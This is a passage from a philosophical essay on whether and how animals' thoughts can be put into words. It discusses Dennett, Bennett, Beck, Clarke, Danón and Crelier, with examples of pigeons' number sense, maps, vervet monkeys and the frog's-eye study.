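Most people who explain what a dog is doing manage well without such a description. Dennett explains their success by the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with the physical stance and the design stance. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, which is reliable but extremely slow. In the design stance, we assume that the thing has a purpose and works properly, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

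The intentional stance is useful because it lets someone predict, for example, a chess computer's next move without knowing anything about its program or circuits. They can list the legal moves, usually a few dozen, and rank them from best to worst, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Even an average player can usually rule out all but four or five. If only one move avoids disaster, the prediction is nearly certain.

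Predictions like these can be accurate even when the thoughts we ascribe are fairly imprecise. If the dog wants food and believes that there is some in the kitchen, it will go to the kitchen, whether we say "dish" or "bowl". We have to know what the agent's beliefs are about and, Dennett says, "at least roughly" how the agent thinks of those things, so that we can tell whether it will make the connections that matter. Brutus, for example, had to recognise the man beside him as Caesar. Likewise, if a dog knows its owner mainly by smell, we need to take that into account when predicting how it will greet the owner through a closed window.

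### Weights, sentences and goats

This tolerance rests on a view about what "that" clauses do. *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) recounts how several philosophers, among them Paul Churchland, Dennett and Davidson, began in the late 1970s and early 1980s to treat reports of belief as a kind of measurement. When we say that a parcel weighs 144 grams, the number picks out one weight from the range of possible weights, but there is no number inside the parcel. In the same way, when we say that Tom believes that snow is white, the clause "that snow is white" may pick out one of Tom's possible states of mind even if nothing in Tom looks like the clause.

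Dennett thinks that numbers do this job better than propositions. We can replace 144 with 2 × 72 because they are the same number. It is harder to say when two sentences express the same proposition. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" presumably do. "Bill hit Sam" and "Sam was hit by Bill" seem to, but it is less clear whether a pompous version that makes Bill the agent of an act of hitting and Sam its victim does too. We could ask whether a person might believe one of these without another, but we can't apply that test to a cat.

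Dennett compares propositions with prices. A goat may be worth fifty dollars, but its value in drachmas or roubles depends on the day, and no neutral scale exists for comparing its value now with its value in ancient Athens. People still trade goats, and economists have learned to work without a universal unit of value. Dennett thinks a theory of belief doesn't need a universal unit of meaning either.

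Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions*, argues that the comparison with measurement fails. A bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds or 1 kilo, and which number we use for its weight depends on our choice of unit. Sentences work similarly, since an English speaker and a French speaker can use different sentences to report one belief. But changing the proposition changes the belief, because the proposition gives the conditions under which the belief is true. Crane compares having a belief to being a son, which means being related to one particular father and involves no choice of unit.

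Joseph Melia replied that some theories do allow a choice. If a proposition is an ordered list of things and relations, we can represent the belief that *a* bears the relation *R* to *b* equally well as ⟨*a*, *R*, *b*⟩ or as ⟨*R*, *a*, *b*⟩. Crane (1992) answered in *Numbers and Propositions* that the two lists play the same role in any theory of belief, so choosing between them is like choosing which sets to build the number 3 from. We must still choose between pounds and kilos after settling how to build numbers, but we have no such further choice after settling how to build propositions.

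Crane's reply works against Melia, but in the dog's case it assumes the point in dispute, which is that each belief has one proposition as its content. If the dog's state does not distinguish a dish from a bucket, there may be no single proposition that makes it the state it is. Crane is right, though, that anyone who rejects his assumption needs more than the analogy to support them. The goat example illustrates what rough content would be like, but evidence that the dog's content is rough has to come from studying the dog.

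### The same sun each day

A speaker who reports a belief has to use some sentence, and that sentence will often contain more distinctions than the facts call for. Dennett therefore warns that when we apply the intentional stance to other creatures, we "risk importing too much clarity, too much distinctness and articulation of content", and so too much organisation. We also risk importing the particular kind of organisation that our own minds have. This is a separate risk, because a model of a dog's mind might contain the right amount of structure and still arrange it in a human way. Dennett expects these problems because simpler creatures do not share all our needs, and so do not share all the desires, mental practices and mental resources that go with them.

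He describes a risk but does not tell anyone to give up the intentional stance. He thinks it helps us organise what we observe and decide where to look next.

Dennett uses the example of tracking the sun. A sunflower turns to face the sun as it crosses the sky, but it cannot follow the sun behind an umbrella or anticipate where it will reappear. An animal might do much better, keeping to the shadows while it hunts or choosing a place for a long nap in the sun that allows for a tree's lengthening shadow. People track the sun too, but they also believe that it is the same sun each day. To show how much this adds, Dennett compares the belief with two silly ones that nobody holds but any reader can tell apart: that the present sun took over from its predecessor on January 1, 1900, and that the latest change of suns happened on June 12, 1986.

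The napping animal would behave the same way whether one sun returned each day or a new one appeared. If we say that a cat expects the sun to come back tomorrow, the word "back" implies that the cat expects the same sun, and nothing it does supports that. We leave a similar question open about the seasons. Spring comes every year, and people no longer ask whether it is the same spring as last time.

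Animals may still keep track of some individuals. Dennett says that they reidentify mates, offspring and favourite food sites. A bird that fed its own chick and drove away the neighbour's would be treating the two chicks differently, and that difference could make it correct to say that the bird recognises its chick. An animal sees only one sun, so it has no occasion to treat that sun differently from another.

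Observers can also wrongly ascribe reasons to an animal. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, working round whatever obstacles it meets. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because the other eggs contain rivals for food and care, but Dennett says the chick has no inkling of this. An observer who says the chick wants to get rid of its rivals will predict its next move well enough, but will have mistaken the reason the behaviour evolved for a reason the chick has in mind.

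### Does a description leave out the content?

Dennett claims that a description of the dog's thoughts could leave "no mysterious residue at all". One might suspect that it would leave out the thoughts themselves, because an account of what an animal responds to and what it does as a result sounds like a description of machinery. It is fair to ask how such an account would capture the content of the thoughts.

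Someone who hears a friend remark that the soup is cold can think the same thing, but reading a description of the discriminations a dog makes does not enable anyone to think the dog's thought. This need not mean that the reader lacks knowledge of the thought's content, just as a person who cannot sing may know every note of a song.

Mistakes raise a harder problem. A belief can be false, so we should be able to tell from an account of an animal's beliefs when the animal is wrong. We can't tell this from a list of the things that trigger its behaviour. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagines an animal that catches flies and sometimes takes in a piece of bark of similar size and shape. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly. We could also say that it thinks "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark, that it always thinks it is getting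 one or the other, or that it always thinks it is getting something small and dark. The animal makes mistakes only on the first report. If we never had grounds for preferring such a report, there would be little point in talking about the animal's beliefs.

Dennett looks for those grounds in evolution: the behaviour survived because it usually brought in flies. (Philosophers have debated theories of this kind mainly using the example of the frog.) Bennett thinks the rest of the animal's behaviour can be enough. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it is after flies and takes in the bark by mistake.

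He generalises this into a rule he calls the unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that no single mechanism explains. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Adding that it thinks there is food nearby explains nothing further. Another animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, prompted by various smells and sounds. In each episode the animal does something likely to bring it food, and the episodes have nothing else in common. Food belongs in the content of its thoughts because we cannot say what unites the behaviour without mentioning food.

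Bennett uses the same method to tell apart two desires a monkey might have when it gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. If it calls in situations where climbing is only one of several ways the others could use the information, the second description is better supported.

So the suspicion about Dennett's descriptions is partly justified. A description of each mechanism separately could be complete as physiology and still leave out what the animal believes. To capture the belief, it must also include what the mechanisms achieve together and what would count as their failing. Even then, it may not pick out a single sentence that states the belief. Bennett says his own method suggests reasons why reports of animals' thoughts often cannot be very precise.

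### Is a rough belief a real one?

Bennett agrees with Dennett that if nothing settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, it does not have to be true that one report is right and we can never find out which. He calls Dennett's case that some content is indeterminate "unanswerable", but says he does not know how much is.

Bennett adds that a sentence can have a more determinate meaning than the thought of the person who utters it, because sentences have separately meaningful parts and thoughts do not. One way to understand this is that the use of the word "beef" in other sentences, about cows, butchers and prices, helps to fix its meaning in "The dish is full of beef", whatever the speaker had in mind. People who believe in a language of thought will reply that thoughts have parts too. But if Bennett is right, some of the precision we take for granted in human thinking belongs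 to the words. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, similarly says that speech gives our states of mind an appearance of precision "thanks to the discreteness of words".

This can make belief look like a convenient fiction. Instrumentalism treats beliefs merely as tools for prediction, while realism holds that something in the world makes reports of belief true or false. The comparison with measurement seems to support instrumentalism. According to *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* (Green, 1999), if reporting attitudes is like measuring, then belief and desire are themselves artifacts of our chosen system of representation.

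Dennett answers with a picture made of dots. It has ten rows of ninety, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black squares with some stray dots. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer, if there are few enough exceptions. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. Talk of beliefs and desires meets a comparable standard. We can predict instantly that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could work this out by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, noting that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but not by betting on them.

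By this standard, rough content can be real, just as the squares are there even if some dots on their edges are hard to assign. Dennett also makes a stronger claim, that when two accounts of someone's beliefs work equally well for prediction, there may be no deeper fact about which one gives the person's real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones each work out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree in outline but differ in detail, so the two men sometimes make different predictions about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. Each attributes his failed predictions to noise, and over the years they do equally well. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen.

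A realist about the dog's beliefs does not have to follow Dennett this far. Whether we say that the dog expects food in its dish or in its bowl, we will make the same predictions. There is a fact about the dog's state, and several English sentences describe it equally well. A realist can accept this and still insist that either Brown or Jones is wrong about Ella.

Dennett declined to say whether his view was realism or instrumentalism, since he thought the view clearer than the labels. Bennett thinks that the word "stance" makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is, because it suggests that we may adopt the stance towards anything we like, including thermostats. He also distinguishes whether a dog believes something from whether beliefs exist as separate items. The dog might believe that dinner is ready without having anything in its head that we could count as one belief. Fodor disagreed,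 holding that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test for whether a pattern is real, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. A pattern passes only if a short program could do the interpreting.

Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, read Dennett as being "realistic" about beliefs without being a realist in Fodor's sense. On this reading, reports of belief describe the world that a brain's mechanisms are designed to cope with, and so tell us about those mechanisms only indirectly. Critics complain that Dennett assumed this view was better than a language of thought, although both account for the same successful predictions. Williams and Barwich reply that we should judge a theory against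 everything else we know, and that Dennett doubted whether a language of thought could faithfully describe the behaviour of animals and infants. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on that doubt being correct, which is a question about how animals' minds work.

### From describing back to expressing

If we can describe an animal's thought, we may be able to use the description to put the thought into a sentence. Crelier (2020), in *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal*, distinguishes two ways of ascribing a thought. In a direct ascription, the speaker claims that the thinker has the concepts used in the report, which Crelier concedes will seldom work for animals. In an indirect ascription, the speaker uses any convenient concepts to pick out a content, then ascribes that content without claiming that the thinker has those concepts. "The dog believes that the head of the bank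 has arrived" can be a good indirect ascription, because people who know about banks can tell from it which person the dog recognises.

The richness of human language then becomes an advantage. Scrub jays hide worms and nuts, and choose what to recover partly by whether the worms will still be fresh. Crelier suggests that when we say a jay thinks the worms are fresh, we tacitly disconnect "fresh" from everything jays know nothing about, such as cooking or the chemistry of food. He quotes Allen's proposal that we might keep deleting and adding such connections until we reached a concept that matched the animal's own.

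The short sentence about fresh worms can be understood correctly only by a hearer who knows which connections to drop, and a list of those connections is a description in Dennett's sense. It seems more accurate to say that the sentence stands in for this description than that it expresses the jay's thought. But Crelier has shown why such sentences are more than a careless habit. They can improve as research continues, because we learn how to interpret the word "fresh" from each discovery about what jays can and cannot distinguish.

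Crelier limits his claim to animals that think with concepts. A jay can treat the same worm as fresh or as rotten, and can treat different foods as rotten in the same way. Crelier counts this as evidence of concepts because it suggests that the jay represents the thing and the property separately. Beck doubts that animals' thoughts have this format. If he is right, adjusting the meaning of "fresh" will not be enough, because the jay's thought may have no part that corresponds to the word.

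## Why do human sentences fit animal thoughts badly?

Beck came to doubt that a jay's thought has a part corresponding to the word "fresh" by way of a puzzle about two claims, which he set out in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013) and which Crelier reports:

- Animals have mental representations with determinate contents, and these representations help to cause what the animals do.
- People are currently unable to state those contents precisely in words.

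Beck calls the second claim "indeterminacy", but he thinks that an animal's thought has a definite content. He therefore has to explain why nobody has managed to state that content, whereas Dennett can say that there is no exact sentence to find because the dog's thought lacks the distinctions found in sentences.

In one study, as Beck describes it, a chimpanzee named Sarah chose a stick rather than a key when she saw a person struggling to reach some bananas, and the key when she saw a person stuck in a cage. The researchers credited her with the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others doubted that these human concepts captured how Sarah saw things. After hundreds of further studies, scientists still disagree about how to describe what chimpanzees understand of other minds.

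### Four explanations

Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, sets out the explanations that Beck considered:

1. Researchers have not yet had enough time.
2. Animals cannot tell us what they think.
3. The contents of animals' thoughts are foreign to us.
4. Animals' thoughts have a different format from sentences.

Beck rejects the suggestion that we just need more time, because we have learned a great deal about animals' minds from forty years of experiments without getting closer to sentences that state their thoughts exactly. Crelier replies that research has made progress. For example, scientists now broadly agree that scrub jays remember when and where they hid particular foods. But this is progress in describing what jays can do. Beck can accept it and still ask why we cannot put animals' thoughts into words after learning so much about them.

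He also doubts that animals' silence is the obstacle. Animals would be easier to study if they could talk, but we often find out what people think without asking. To learn whether a guest prefers pears to apples, we can offer both on several occasions and see which the guest takes. Experimenters can do something similar with animals, though good experiments are hard to design. Language doesn't automatically solve the problem either. After researchers taught Sarah a rudimentary language, they still had to work out what her words meant.

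Beck objects to the idea that animals' contents are too foreign, pointing out that people master foreign contents by studying them. A first-year student may be baffled by Aristotle's word *eudaimonia*, often translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", but a scholar who has spent a lifetime on the *Nicomachean Ethics* understands it and can use it to explain Aristotle's theory. Physics students likewise learn what an inertial frame is. Beck adds that animals' contents may not be very foreign anyway. The psychologist Susan Carey has gathered evidence that humans and some other species share a set of innate systems, which she calls core cognition, for representing things such as physical objects, agents and goals. An animal's thought about an object may therefore resemble one that every human infant has.

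### Translating the *Mona Lisa*

The remaining explanation is the format of animal thoughts, which Beck supports with an argument about translation. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "Schnee ist weiss", and her friends nod. This tells us little, since the sentence could express any of countless truths. But suppose they also accept "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss", reject "Schnee ist rot", and accept "Schnee!" only when there is snow around. Because the same words recur, we can make a good guess at what each one means, and so at what the sentence means. Quine, who made this kind of case famous, thought that several equally good translations would always remain, but the recurring words still rule out many bad ones. If animals' thoughts have no parts that match our words, we can't use this method on them.

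Beck compares putting an animal's thought into a human sentence to translating the *Mona Lisa*. We could say that the painting depicts a woman smirking slyly, but there are countless ways to smirk slyly and this doesn't specify hers. We could instead list the colour at every point on the canvas, but Beck objects that this would give instructions for reproducing the picture without translating it. Similarly, a list of the keys to press to type out a newspaper's front page would be about keys, even if the page was about income inequality.

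Fodor contrasted pictures with sentences by how they divide into parts. "John loves Mary" has natural parts, such as "John" and "loves Mary", but "John … Mary" is not one of them. Every piece of a photograph of John pictures some part of the scene, however we cut it, and no piece names John while another describes him. Danón adds that the parts of a drawing may get their meaning from the whole. A child can use the same triangle as a roof in one drawing and as an ice-cream cone in another, while "green" means the same colour whether we apply it to a roof or a leaf.

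Beck claims only that animals do not think in anything like human sentences, not that they think in pictures. But a format can differ greatly from a sentence and still be easy to put into words. The mercury in a thermometer is structured nothing like a sentence, but we can say that it indicates 20 degrees because we have a numeral for every mark on the scale. So Beck needs to identify a feature of animals' formats that makes their thoughts hard to put into words. He has looked for it in how those thoughts recombine.

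### The generality constraint

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on conceptual thought that he called the generality constraint. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, takes it to require that mental states with conceptual content be able to recombine. In a simple form:

A thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*.

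Anyone who can think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry can also think that the cat is hungry. Speakers can easily form the new sentence because "hungry" keeps its meaning when they move it from one sentence to another. If an animal could think of the cat as asleep and the dog as hungry, but never of the cat as hungry, that would be a good reason to doubt that its thoughts consist of separate parts for the cat, the dog, sleep and hunger.

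Beck holds that animals' thoughts fail this test and that animals therefore have no concepts in the strict sense. Danón agrees that they fail the strongest versions of the test, but she would credit a creature with concepts of some kind if it came close enough to passing. They disagree partly about the word "concept", but whether animals' thoughts recombine as sentences do is a factual question that scientists can study with numbers.

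### Eight, nine and ten

People and many other animals can compare the sizes of two groups at a glance, without counting. Psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system, or number sense. It becomes less reliable as the ratio between the two numbers approaches 1 to 1, a pattern called Weber's law. Twenty dots are obviously more than ten, but they look much the same as nineteen.

*Grey Parrot Number Acquisition* (2018) describes how macaques and pigeons learned to touch sets of one to four items in ascending order of number. They then correctly ordered new sets of one to four items, and then sets of five to nine, which they had not been trained on. In *Shared System for Ordering Small and Large Numbers in Monkeys and Humans*, rhesus monkeys learned a numerical rule with the values 1 to 9 and extended it to 10, 15, 20 and 30. Across this range, their accuracy and speed depended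 on the ratio between the two numbers they were comparing.

Beck built his argument on an older study, in which Mark Rilling and Colin McDiarmid tested pigeons. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose that a pigeon can tell two quantities apart only if the smaller is at most four fifths of the larger. It can represent 8 as less than 10, and it can represent 9 as less than 40. If these thoughts consisted of movable parts, the pigeon could swap the parts and get two more:

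| Thought | Smaller ÷ larger | Within the pigeon's limit of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 is less than 10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 9 is less than 40 | 0.225 | Yes |
| 8 is less than 40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 9 is less than 10 | 0.90 | No |

The pigeon can represent 9, 10, and one quantity as less than another, but it can't represent 9 as less than 10. An English speaker who understands "9", "10" and "less than" would have no trouble understanding "9 is less than 10". Saying that the pigeon represents only "roughly 9" and "roughly 10" doesn't solve the problem, because it still couldn't represent roughly 9 as less than roughly 10. If Beck is right, the sentence "The pigeon takes 8 to be less than 10" is misleading even when the pigeon gets the answer right, because it suggests that the pigeon could also think that 9 is less than 10.

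Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, objects that the argument treats the pigeon's limit as a cliff edge, when in fact performance falls off gradually. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model such judgements, shows what a gradual decline looks like. In a common version, each number *n* produces a noisy estimate with an average of *n* and a standard deviation of *wn*, where *w* measures how noisy the animal's number sense is. The chance of judging correctly that *m* is less than *n* is

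Φ((*n* − *m*) / (*w*√(*m*² + *n*²)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *w* is 0.2, the animal will be right almost every time about 9 and 40, about 78 per cent of the time about 8 and 10, and about 64 per cent of the time about 9 and 10. Guessing would make it right half the time. The comparison of 9 with 10 is harder than the others, but the animal can still make it.

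An experiment with too few trials can make a gradual decline in accuracy look like a sharp limit. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-old infants displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. The infants looked longer when the number changed to 16 or 4, but not when it changed to 12, and the researchers concluded that infants can tell two numbers apart only if one is at least twice the other. Clarke replies that they ran too few trials to detect a weaker ability to distinguish closer numbers. In a much longer experiment by Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda, adults told 50 dots from 51 more often than they would have by guessing. The model in which accuracy declines gradually predicted the answers of 398 of the 410 participants, and did so significantly better than a model in which people give up and guess when a comparison gets too hard.

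Clarke says that Beck has acknowledged this problem, which removes the clearest example of an animal that has all the parts of a thought but can't put them together. A pigeon that can represent 9 and 10 at all can presumably represent 9 as less than 10, although it will often make mistakes. Clarke also treats this ability as evidence that the pigeon's thoughts have parts that can be recombined, which would explain why a creature that can compare 50 with 25, and 51 with 100, can also compare 50 with 51.

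### What does the number sense represent?

Clarke still agrees with Beck that the number sense has an analogue format, in which some quantity in the brain varies with the number it represents. He illustrates this by imagining that we keep score at a football match by pouring a glass of water into a team's bucket each time it scores. If a glass holds 250 ml, then 1,500 ml stands for six goals. If we pour in a hurry, though, one team's glass might deliver between 200 and 280 ml and the other's between 220 and 300 ml. The buckets will still show the right winner if a team wins 2–1, since its bucket will hold at least 400 ml and the loser's at most 300. But if a team wins 4–3, it could have as little as 800 ml while the loser has as much as 900. Mistakes become more likely as the ratio of the scores approaches 1 to 1, as Weber's law predicts.

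"This team has scored six goals" states exactly what a bucket with six glassfuls represents, even though the buckets are nothing like sentences. We can say this because we know the buckets are for counting whole goals, so half a glassful does not stand for half a goal. We are less sure what the quantity in the pigeon's brain stands for. Clarke lists several possibilities for what a number sense represents when it responds to six dots. It might represent exactly six, though it sometimes gets the number wrong, or it might represent "sixish" or a range such as five to seven. Clarke prefers a range with some probability or level of confidence attached.

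Researchers do not even agree that the content is a number. Clarke and Beck argued in 2021 that the number sense represents numbers, including fractions such as 3.5 but not irrational numbers such as √2. An illusion supports their view. When thin lines join pairs of dots into dumbbells, people see fewer items than when the lines float free, even if they try to ignore the lines. This suggests that the system responds to how many separate things there are. *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS* (2021) replies that a simpler explanation is that the system represents pure magnitudes, which are roughly amounts that can be larger or smaller than one another without being numbers. On this view, even the cautious report that the pigeon sees "about six" dots wrongly credits it with representing a number.

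This dispute supports Beck's claim that we can't yet state animals' thoughts precisely, but it counts against his explanation, because both sides can accept that the number sense has an analogue format and still disagree about what it represents.

The format may also be somewhat like a sentence's. Hilary Barth and colleagues showed five-year-olds two groups of blue dots that moved behind a block, one after the other. The children could say, better than chance, whether there were more blue dots behind the block or red dots on the screen. Clarke thinks they kept track of the hidden group and updated the number they assigned to it. That would require one part of the representation to pick out the group and another to give its size, much as the subject and predicate do in "That group is about six". If animals' number sense works the same way, this sentence would match the structure of an animal's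 thought quite well, even though the part that corresponds to "about six" is a quantity and not a word.

### Maps

A thermometer varies in only one dimension, since its mercury can only rise or fall. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* extends the same idea to things with more dimensions, such as maps, photographs and three-dimensional models. Maps are a plausible format for animals' thoughts about places, particularly because neuroscientists can work out a rat's location from its brain activity.

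Suppose we draw a map of a garden with a shed, a pond 30 metres north of the shed and an oak 40 metres east of the shed. The map also shows that the pond and the oak are 50 metres apart, although we never measured that distance. If we wrote the two measurements as sentences instead, we would have to work out the third distance. A map of ten landmarks fixes 45 distances, and moving one landmark changes nine of them at once. Someone who listed the distances in sentences would have to correct nine sentences, and missing one could leave a list that no garden could fit.

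In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp pointed out that the parts of maps can be recombined, as the parts of sentences can. If we can draw the pond north of the shed, we can also draw the shed north of the pond. So a creature whose thoughts recombine in an orderly way need not be thinking in sentences. But Camp argued that maps cannot properly represent the generalisations that sentences easily express with words such as "every" and "some", and it is hard to see how an ordinary map could show that a bone is under either the oak or the beech.

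Michael Rescorla pointed out another difference between maps and sentences. If a map marks petrol stations but shows none along a certain road, we conclude that the road has none. We have no reason to conclude this when a list of sentences does not mention a petrol station there. He took this as a reason to doubt that the symbols on a map work like the predicates in a sentence.

Rescorla also applied the idea of thinking in maps to an old story, told by the Greek philosopher Chrysippus, about a dog that chases its prey to a place where three paths meet. The dog sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the prey went one of three ways, that it did not go the first way or the second, and that it therefore went the third. That would require thoughts containing "or" and "not". Rescorla suggested that the dog might instead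 have several maps of where the prey went, and treat some as more probable than others. If the dog starts by treating the three paths as equally likely, and picks up a scent nine times out of ten when there is one, then smelling nothing on two paths raises the probability of the third from 33 per cent to 83 per cent, and the dog could choose that path without any thought containing "or" or "not".

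### Do some animals think in sentences?

Other philosophers hold that animals do think in something like sentences, and some include even insects. A honeybee that has found food dances in the hive. The angle of the dance indicates the food's direction relative to the sun, and the length of one part of the dance indicates its distance. Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey argued that bees' representations recombine systematically. For example, a bee that can represent food as 200 metres away towards the sun, and as 600 metres away in the opposite direction, can also represent it as 600 metres away towards the sun. They argued that a language of thought best explains this. Camp's point about maps weakens their argument, because an inner map would allow the same recombinations.

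Carruthers defended the idea that insects have concepts by relaxing the generality constraint. On his view, a creature has a concept if it can combine it with some of its other concepts, even if not all. Bees can meet this standard, but that does not make English sentences fit their thoughts any better. When we say that a bee believes there is nectar north of the hive, we use words that we can also use in countless sentences about things a bee could never think about.

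Vertebrates offer richer evidence. According to a review of the essay collection *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, Eric Saidel argues that many animals represent their goals separately from the means of reaching them. Such an animal could presumably pursue an old goal by a new means. *Prelinguistic Thought* (Gallistel, 2011) reviews animal research that bears on whether abstract representation depends on language, as a suggestion by Noam Chomsky might imply.

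The most ambitious case comes from Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, who defended the language of thought in 2022. They treat sentence-like format as a set of properties that tend to occur together, including having separate parts, a subject and a predicate, and logical words such as "not" and "or", and being available for many different inferences.

A test with four cups is meant to detect whether animals think with logical concepts such as "or" and "not". The experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups, then shows the animal that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a treat, while each cup in the untouched pair has an even chance of containing one. An animal that merely avoided the empty cup would choose equally among the other three. Baboons and a grey parrot have chosen the certain cup more often than that, as they would if they had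 reasoned "this one or that one; not this one; so that one". But Rescorla's explanation of Chrysippus's dog also fits these results. Seeing an empty cup raises the probability that its partner holds a treat from one half to one and leaves the probabilities for the other pair unchanged, so an animal that keeps track of probabilities will also choose correctly.

*Animal thought exceeds language-of-thought* (2023) disputes a claim it attributes to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, that all complex reasoning in animals and infants involves language-like structures. It accepts that animals have mental representations but denies that abstract concepts best explain their complexity. The evidence has not settled the dispute, which may not have a single answer. The same animal could use a mental map to find its way home and something closer to sentences to keep track of its companions.

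### Unfamiliar contents

Even if an animal thought in a sentence-like format, English might not fit its thoughts, because its inner "words" might not mean the same as any of ours. Danón gives the example of a physics teacher and a student, who presumably think in the same format but have different concepts of time. She argues that Beck was wrong to dismiss foreign content as an explanation, and that we need it as well as the explanation based on format.

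Danón first challenges Beck's example of the scholar. A lifetime of study may enable someone to understand *eudaimonia*, but that does not mean they can find an English phrase with the same meaning. Translators often rely instead on footnotes, paraphrases and prefaces, which describe what the Greek word means without expressing it. For some such words, translators have lacked an equivalent for far longer than the forty years Beck allows for research on animals.

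She is also unpersuaded by the appeal to core cognition. We may share some contents with animals and still lack words for them, because our words express concepts that we acquire later. Carey's work indicates that infants expect solid objects not to pass through one another. The adult concept of matter as made of particles partly conflicts with this expectation. Beck himself accepts that language does not capture core cognition precisely, even in people.

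Danón then argues that words fit animals' thoughts worse than they fit paintings. The word "woman" leaves out almost everything about the *Mona Lisa*, but what it conveys is exactly right. If format were the only obstacle, we should find similarly general words for what animals think. Danón tests this with an experiment by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth. They waited until several female vervet monkeys were sitting together with none of their young in sight, then played one youngster's cries through a hidden loudspeaker. Its mother tended to look towards the sound or approach it, and the other females often looked at her.

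So the other females evidently know something about which youngster belongs with which female. "Mother" seems too specific a word for it, since we have no reason to think that vervets know about giving birth or could understand adoption. The word "relative" is too general in one way, but it is also too specific, because it implies shared blood or descent. Danón finds the same problem with ground squirrels, which know where a rattlesnake is most dangerous and how to drive one off. "Rattlesnake" involves the idea of a reptile, and "predator" involves the idea of an animal that kills members of other species. "Food" is too general for what a dog is looking for when it digs for a bone, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables or noodles.

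Danón recognises that two or three examples can't rule out a general word that fits. We might say that the females think the youngster "goes with" its mother, which implies nothing about birth or blood. This may be as accurate as "woman" is for the painting. But "goes with" would be equally true of two monkeys that feed together, so it doesn't tell us what the females know about this pair. To describe what they know, we would have to explain how they respond to the cries.

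Danón thinks that format causes trouble mainly by leading us to expect the wrong further thoughts. If we say that one chimpanzee thinks another outranks it, we can insert "not" in the English sentence, and we may then assume without evidence that the chimpanzee could also think that the other does not outrank it. If we say that a dog sees that another dog is angry, we may assume that it has a separate representation of anger, which it could also apply to a cat or a person. But the dog may recognise only a particular combination of posture, sound and smell in dogs. Either report could adequately explain what the animal does now and still lead us to predict wrongly what it would do in a new situation.

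Beck could reply that unfamiliar content and unfamiliar format are connected. A creature whose format can't represent "not" or "some" can't have thoughts with those contents. Danón accepts this connection, but the example of the physics teacher and student shows that contents can also differ for other reasons.

Crelier also thinks Beck overstates the difference between animal thoughts and foreign human ideas. Beck contrasts animals with what he calls best cases, such as two people watching snow fall through a window. Each can be fairly sure the other is thinking that it is snowing, and Beck thinks we can never be that sure what an animal is thinking. Crelier replies, much as Starzak and Newen did to Davidson and Stich, that reports of human thoughts are never perfectly precise either. He also points out that our ancestors made tools before they could speak, and presumably had thoughts much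 like those of other primates. It would be surprising if their descendants lost all such thoughts when they acquired language.

On this view, we learn what a jay thinks much as we learn what Aristotle meant, through long explanations that correct our first guesses. Crelier concedes that the evidence is poorer for animals because they can't explain themselves in words. He also leaves aside thoughts that don't consist of concepts, so he hasn't answered Beck's worry about format.

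But he does seem right about unfamiliar content. Scholars who can't find an English equivalent of *eudaimonia* use the Greek word and explain it, and their readers learn it from the explanations. Biologists could do the same for a dog by inventing a word for the things it treats as bones. Readers would understand that word less securely than a scholar understands Greek, because dogs can't correct people who misuse it.

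## What does a frog represent when it snaps at a pellet?

Dogs and jays do so many things in so many circumstances that nobody has yet fully described even one of their thoughts. Philosophers have therefore spent decades arguing about a much simpler case. A frog will shoot out its tongue at a small pellet flicked past it, as it would at a fly. Biologists know a good deal about how frogs and toads do this. If facts about an animal's nerves, behaviour and evolution can settle exactly what it represents, they ought to settle it here.

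### Bug perceivers and cardboard worms

A frog hunts by sight but will starve surrounded by food that does not move. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded signals from single fibres of the optic nerve to find out what a frog's eyes send to its brain. They placed each frog facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere and moved small objects across the metal with a magnet on the other side.

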